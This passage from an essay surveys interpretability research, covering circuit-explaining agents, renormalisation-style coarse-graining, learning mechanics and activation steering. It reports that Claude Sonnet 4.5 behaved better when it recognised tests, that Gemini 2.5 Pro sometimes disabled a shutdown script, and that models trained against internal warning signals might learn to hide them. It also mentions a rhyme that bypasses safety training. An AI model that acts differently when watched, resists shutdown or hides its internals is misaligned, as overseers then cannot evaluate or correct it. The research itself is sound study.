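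Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They answered an important question while understanding very little of the model. But the correction was only partial, so 8% might be an underestimate.

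In another case, researchers at Google DeepMind explained a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down if it asked for its next maths problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its written reasoning showed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

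Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and studying its mechanism to using a debugger. Two explanations of a model's behaviour, one innocent and one not, may predict the same results in every test, in which case they can be told apart only by studying the mechanism. Gao also expects that knowing why a safety method works will be more useful for future models than knowing that it worked on an old one.

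Gao says researchers can measure their progress, though they have a long way to go. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise. But OpenAI's sparse models can do a task with about six neurons and attention channels. The well-known GPT-2 circuit that predicts "Mary", a task of similar complexity, contains over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A person can often fully understand one of the sparse models' circuits in a day.

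At a day each, a million circuits would take about 4,000 working years to explain. Gao's plan depends on reducing the time per circuit. Researchers would first explain a model as capable as GPT-1, the 2018 forerunner of ChatGPT, and look for patterns that recur in many circuits. They would then use those patterns to explain a model like GPT-2 faster. This could work if most circuits are variations on a few designs. But Gao admits that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, so a day is probably too low an estimate for an average circuit.

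The first commenter on Gao's post doubts that the ambitious goal is coherent. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Given enough time, they might be able to answer any particular question about it, but to be certain of the answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. If the aim is only a well-supported answer, the commenter asks why anyone would call it ambitious. A mathematician raised the separate possibility that every small region of inputs has a valid explanation even though no single explanation covers them all.

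The disagreement is partly about how to use limited time. Nanda and colleagues want research to be useful within about ten years and see a substantial chance that advanced AI will arrive sooner. A commenter on their post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Another commenter, on Gao's post, argued that the pragmatic approach will work only for a limited time, because if developers train a model against a warning signal from its internals, the model may learn to hide whatever caused the signal. That commenter's hopes for the ambitious approach rest partly on AI doing much of the work.

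### AI agents as readers

A million hours of reading is more manageable if AI agents can do it, and they have begun to do parts of it with uneven success. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group related ones. On questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Its groups were about as interpretable as those made by people. The researchers then had it annotate 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, and used a language model to choose which were interesting enough for a person to read.

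Grouping features is easier than working out what a component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits with 163 components. Each circuit followed a known program for a task such as counting or sorting, so every component had a right answer. The agent observed a component, proposed what it did, tested the proposal by intervening on the circuit, and tried again if the test failed.

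The best agent assigned 79% of components to the correct one of five general roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The agents did worse at describing exactly what each component did, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The best agent correctly identified the task of 83% of the circuits, but it could also see examples of their inputs and outputs. On a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, one agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

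The stronger agents usually proposed sensible ideas but had trouble checking them. They planned incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run, or never reached a conclusion. Code from the agent based on GPT-5.4 ran without errors only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well have fixed much of this, since writing working code is among the skills AI has improved at fastest.

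Designing a good test is harder, even for people. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers edited a direction in a model's activations and changed its answer as predicted. But the edit worked by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so it didn't show how the model usually produces the answer. An agent that only checked whether its edit worked would have accepted the wrong explanation.

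The agents are also hard to evaluate on real models, because nobody knows the right answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component on average. It agreed with the experts fairly often, but so did a language model that was given a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, seemed to have memorised the published account of at least one circuit and could guess parts of others from superficial clues.

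The experts weren't always right either. One paper had described an attention head as attending to the previous token. After the agent failed to confirm this, Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Agreement with experts can therefore overstate or understate an agent's skill.

Small error rates also add up when explanations have to be combined. If an agent is right about each component 79% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten components of a circuit right only about 9% of the time. Automation reduces the work of producing a million explanations far more than the work of making sure they are correct.

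### Explanations that only an AI can hold

Suppose agents explained all million components correctly, and anyone could ask them questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that someone understands a thing when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. By that standard, the agents might understand the network, but the people asking the questions wouldn't yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish believing an oracle because it has usually been right from believing an explanation because of its content. People who trust the agents only for their track record are in much the same position with the agents as they were with the original network.

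A description in plain words doesn't necessarily explain anything. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary text, then tries to rebuild the activations from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such descriptions identify an internal state without explaining it. Similarly, a library shelf number is enough to find a book but doesn't explain its contents.

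If each explanation is short enough to read and predicts the result of an experiment, people can check a random sample, which is better than relying on a track record. Someone who checks 300 explanations and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the million are wrong. The understanding of an airliner is similarly spread across many engineers, with at least one who understands each part.

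This would be enough for people to understand one output, because they could read the explanations of the 200 or so components involved. It would also let them confirm that a model contains a particular mechanism once an agent had found it. But 1% of a million is 10,000 unexplained or wrongly explained components. To conclude that a model has no hidden way of detecting tests, people would still have to trust the agents about nearly everything they hadn't read themselves.

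## Describing the whole without listing its components

Physicists often predict what a large system will do without tracking each part, as when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. If similar summaries exist for neural networks, researchers could answer some questions about a model without examining a million components.

### Averaging away the details

The standard method is *coarse-graining*, which replaces many detailed variables with a few that suffice at a larger scale. For example, suppose two materials are each a long row of atoms that act as tiny magnets. In material A, each atom's magnetisation is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In material B, three quarters of the atoms have a magnetisation of 0, and the rest have +2 or −2 equally often. The magnetisation has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both materials, but its average fourth power is 1 in A and 4 in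 B.

Suppose we now group the atoms into pairs, replace each pair with its average, and multiply by √2 to restore the original variance. The average fourth power becomes 2 in A and 3.5 in B. A second round gives 2.5 and 3.25. After ten rounds, each block contains 1,024 atoms and the two figures are almost equal, at 2.998 and 3.001.

Suppose instead that every atom leans slightly upwards, with an average of 0.01. Each round multiplies this average by √2. After twenty rounds, a block contains about a million atoms and its average is about 10, much larger than the random variation. Physicists call this repeated averaging and rescaling *renormalisation*. They call a quantity *relevant* if it grows during the process and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. Renormalisation is useful when nearly all the details are irrelevant, because a theory of large blocks then needs only the few quantities that remain.

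The atoms in this example are independent, but in most materials atoms affect their neighbours, so physicists also track how strongly neighbouring blocks affect each other. If the correlation between two atoms falls by 10% with each step along the row, it is about 0.00003 at 100 steps, so large enough blocks are nearly independent. Unlike atoms in a row, the neurons in a layer have no natural order, so someone who wants to average neighbouring neurons must first decide which ones are neighbours.

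### Biology, physics and the rare input

The 2025 online essay that compared a network to a gas contrasts two ways of studying language models. The "biological" approach breaks a model into features and circuits, which can add complexity by producing millions of features that someone has to interpret. The "physics" approach looks for a few general laws. Its author hopes for something like a second law of thermodynamics for AI and cites evidence that different models develop similar internal patterns, but accepts that the biological approach has produced more practical results so far, such as finding the sources of some errors.

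A commenter objected that the contrast is too neat, since some biologists use statistical physics and physicists also study abrupt changes. The commenter's more serious objection was that if a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safety training, a variable that averages over millions of parameters cannot reveal the problem. Suppose a researcher monitors the average of a million activations, and a rare prompt raises ten of them by 5. The average rises by only 0.00005, but those ten activations could still determine the model's answer.

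### A limit on what the ignored parts can do

A good coarse theory can answer this objection by also limiting the error from whatever it ignores. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose theories of this kind for neural networks. Let *c* be the coarse variables, let *d* and *d*′ be any two settings of the ignored details, and let *X* be something a safety researcher wants to measure. The guarantee would be

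|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε.

However rare or harmful a change in the details was, it could not alter the measurement by more than ε.

The row of magnets has such a limit automatically, because reversing one atom in a block of 1,024 changes the block's plain average by 2/1,024, or about 0.002, regardless of the other atoms. A network has no automatic limit, so it could contain a component that is inactive on almost every input but determines the answer when a particular phrase appears. Researchers who ignored that component would fail to prove the guarantee, and they would learn from the failure that their description was missing something important.

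The proposed method would take a set of features, a scale for grouping them, the measurements to preserve and an acceptable error. It would produce a smaller set of features, rank them by influence and limit the effect of the rest. Feature splitting would then be a normal result of choosing a finer scale.

So far this is a research plan, with no experiments of its own in the main text. Greenspan and colleagues want to build a toy model that shows how features combine at different scales, then a general tool for real networks. They warn that researchers might choose the wrong scale, or discard a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, one that shrinks under averaging but still affects large-scale behaviour. They also think a probabilistic guarantee is easier to achieve than a strict one. A probabilistic guarantee would weaken their answer to the commenter, because even if it held for all but one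 input in a million, it could still fail on the rhyme.

Parameter decomposition already tests for such a limit by letting an opponent change the parts labelled unimportant. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, the opponent could change the predictions almost completely, so no useful value of ε held for their list of important parts.

### Renormalising a network

Unlike in physics, there is no agreed meaning of "scale" for a network or its data, as Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) point out in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They order the patterns that kernel regression learns, its eigenmodes, from the easiest to the hardest. With *P* training examples, a network learns the fraction

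λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of pattern *k*, where λₖ is its eigenvalue and κ sets the amount of noise in training. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−(1+α)), the border between learned and unlearned patterns is near

k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

This is the same formula as the one for the number of quanta a network learns from limited data, with κ replacing the threshold τ, although the network learns each pattern gradually.

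Peraza Coppola and colleagues average over the hardest patterns and calculate how this changes the equations for the rest. They find that certain differences between networks matter less as the amount of data grows, much as the difference between materials A and B faded in larger blocks. But their theory covers only networks that differ slightly from an idealised, infinitely wide one. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) proves that trained networks extract the same large-scale features as renormalisation, but only under a correspondence between the two that its authors chose.

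Experiments have mostly used simple tasks. *Renormalization Redux*, an online post, describes promising results on handwritten digits but expresses doubt that they will carry over to more capable models. A network can classify these digits using little more than correlations, which isn't enough for language.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, averaged over the neurons of a trained network with 500 hidden neurons that had learned addition modulo 97. They measured how strongly each pair of neurons interacted, based on how much the two were active on the same inputs and how similarly they affected the output. They then arranged the neurons in a row so that strongly interacting ones were close together, and merged neighbours into 250 blocks.

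The researchers described each network using only two numbers, the average interaction between nearest neighbours and the average between next-nearest neighbours. They measured how merging changed these numbers at 65 combinations of training time and weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. Near the point where the network began to solve new problems, merging multiplied small differences by about 1.57 in one direction and 1.62 in another. Using formulas from physics, they turned these two factors into five predictions about the transition. For example, they predicted that doubling the modulus would reduce the relative spread in when different runs succeed by 38%, and the measured trend corresponds to a 39% reduction. All five predicted exponents were within 10% of the measured ones.

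The agreement is surprisingly good, but the researchers fitted the measured exponents over different ranges of training time, which gave them some freedom. Interaction strength also depended only weakly on distance along the row. The closest 2.5% of pairs interacted just 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest 2.5%, even though the researchers had ordered the neurons to bring strongly interacting pairs together. They tracked only two differences, and both grew, so the experiment could not show whether most other details fade, which is what makes coarse-graining useful. The theory also doesn't explain how the network adds, whereas the account based on angles did explain this for a similar network.

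### Laws of training

Other researchers look for laws about how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this field *learning mechanics* in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and argue that each field needs the other. Michaud, the main advocate of the quanta hypothesis, is one of the paper's 14 authors.

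One of their best examples concerns *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most steeply. Near the bottom of a valley with sharpness *s*, let *x* be a weight's distance from its best value. The loss is then sx²/2 plus a constant, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *x* to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

If *s* is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so the weight overshoots by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the sharpness exceeds 200.

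In networks of three designs that learned to classify small photographs, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed there. This happened at several values of the learning rate η. Theorists can partly explain why it stays there: the overshooting tends to push the weights towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why the sharpness rises, except in simplified networks. The law describes an important property of training without referring to any feature or circuit. However, the experiments used the whole training set for every step, whereas developers of large models use small batches.

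In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate normally fell as the layers became wider, but it stayed nearly the same when researchers rescaled the initial weights and learning rates according to a theory of very wide networks. Developers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small, cheap model and use the result for a large one. In an interview published by Imbue, a company that supported the research, Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the full-sized one, and says developers used the method widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

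Ganguli gives another example of a law about the whole, which may explain why large networks rarely get stuck in training until the loss is already low. A network is stuck only if the loss doesn't fall in any direction. If there were ten directions, and the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each, independently of the others, the chance that it rises in all ten would be about one in a thousand. With a thousand directions, the chance would be about one in 10³⁰¹. Directions in a real network aren't independent, so this is only a rough argument.

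These laws don't explain what a network has learned or why it gave a particular answer. Simon and colleagues agree that learning mechanics alone is too low-level for questions about meaning. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, so the objection about rare inputs applies more to their approach than to scale-aware interpretability. Their open problems include predicting the exponents of scaling laws and defining a feature mathematically.

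But learning mechanics could help determine when a network has components to find. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. The researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a number chosen before training. When the number was 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three original neurons. When it was 30, the weights hardly moved and formed no recognisable groups, although the loss still fell.

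### Directions for broad traits

Representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, starts from behaviour that people already care about, such as honesty. *REVEAL* (2026) describes the approach's two operations, *reading* a concept from a model's activations and *controlling* the model by changing them. Both usually rely on contrasting examples. If the average activations are (3, 1) on honest text and (1, 1) on dishonest text, the difference gives the direction (2, 0). Researchers can read the concept by measuring how far new activations lie along this direction, or control the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations.

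*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) applied this to models that stop following a document faithfully when it conflicts with their alignment training. The researchers compared Gemma-3-27B-IT's activations on 82 pairs of documents, with one document in each pair opposing the model's training and the other agreeing with it. A single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in the differences. Steering along a corresponding direction raised the share of faithful answers from 76% to 93% in a test on 100 cases. In a smaller test, the benefit collapsed when the steering was about twice as strong as the best setting. The researchers therefore warn against treating the direction as a clean control, and say it does not represent faithfulness as a value.

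A direction that looks general may also be specific to one task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions for correct answers on different tasks were nearly perpendicular, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the others. This would explain why a probe trained on one task often fails on another. If a model has a separate correctness direction for each kind of task, researchers would still have to list those directions to describe it.

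Steering can also improve a model's score without improving its judgement. Suppose a model answers "true" too often on a test where most statements are false. Steering it towards "false" will raise its score even if it is no better at telling true statements from false ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that shifts like this could give a false impression of safety.

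*AntiPaSTO* (2026) cites evidence that directions based on average differences are unreliable because concepts often don't vary along a straight line. The days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle, are an extreme case. A straight path across the circle passes through the centre, which represents no day. Results on personality traits also conflict, according to *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), and steering can make a model's text less fluent.

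### A few local circuits and a background

Representation engineering is only partly an alternative to decomposition, because a direction for honesty is itself a component, which researchers pick out without listing the others. They still have to assume premise 1, that the computation divides into components, at least for the trait they study. They don't need premises 5 and 6, because they don't try to explain all the components and combine the explanations.

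Scale-aware interpretability depends more explicitly on decomposition because it starts with a set of features. The set doesn't have to be uniquely correct, since physicists can often reach the same large-scale theory by different routes. But if the features leave out part of the computation, as sparse autoencoder features do, a guarantee about combining them won't cover the missing part. Researchers can use learning mechanics to predict sharpness or choose a learning rate without identifying components, but these are different questions from those that scale-aware interpretability addresses.

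A proposal based on *Anderson localisation* combines the two approaches. In a regular crystal, waves spread through the whole material. Anderson showed that enough disorder can confine a wave to a small region. Outside that region, the wave's strength typically falls as e^(−r/ξ), where *r* is the distance and ξ is a constant. If ξ is five atoms, the strength at 50 atoms is about 0.005% of its original value. A physicist can then study one region in detail and ignore most of the material, with a known limit on the error.

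*Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, an online post, suggests that something similar might be provable for neural networks. A few local circuits would produce each behaviour, and the rest of the network would affect those circuits only through a few summary quantities. The proof would rely on assumptions about the training data rather than the weights, where a misaligned model might hide something. The post's author hopes this would also show where to look for deception, since the simplest local interactions couldn't do the reasoning that deception requires.

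In the comments on *Renormalization Redux*, one of its authors compares this to a metal with impurities. Physicists can calculate the effects of the nearest impurities one by one and treat distant ones as random noise. Researchers would similarly decompose a network to find the few circuits that matter for an answer, and use a coarse theory to describe everything else. This would change what they need from premise 4, because the other components could be numerous and active as long as their combined effect was simple.

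The localisation post calls itself "half fever dream", and its author doesn't believe in the exact model it describes. Localisation is also far from guaranteed in physics. In a single row of atoms, even slight disorder confines almost every wave, but in a three-dimensional solid, weak disorder leaves many waves free to spread because they have more ways around each obstacle. Neurons in a typical layer can connect to every neuron in the next, so little would stop a signal from spreading. Anderson's original theory also dealt with waves that don't affect one another, whereas a network is full of nonlinear interactions.

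Researchers could test the idea on the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Six of its subcomponents could predict "her" on their own, but not when an opponent switched others back on. A successful theory of the background would have to predict the combined effect of the thousands of remaining subcomponents from a few summary quantities. It would also have to predict how far an opponent could change that effect.
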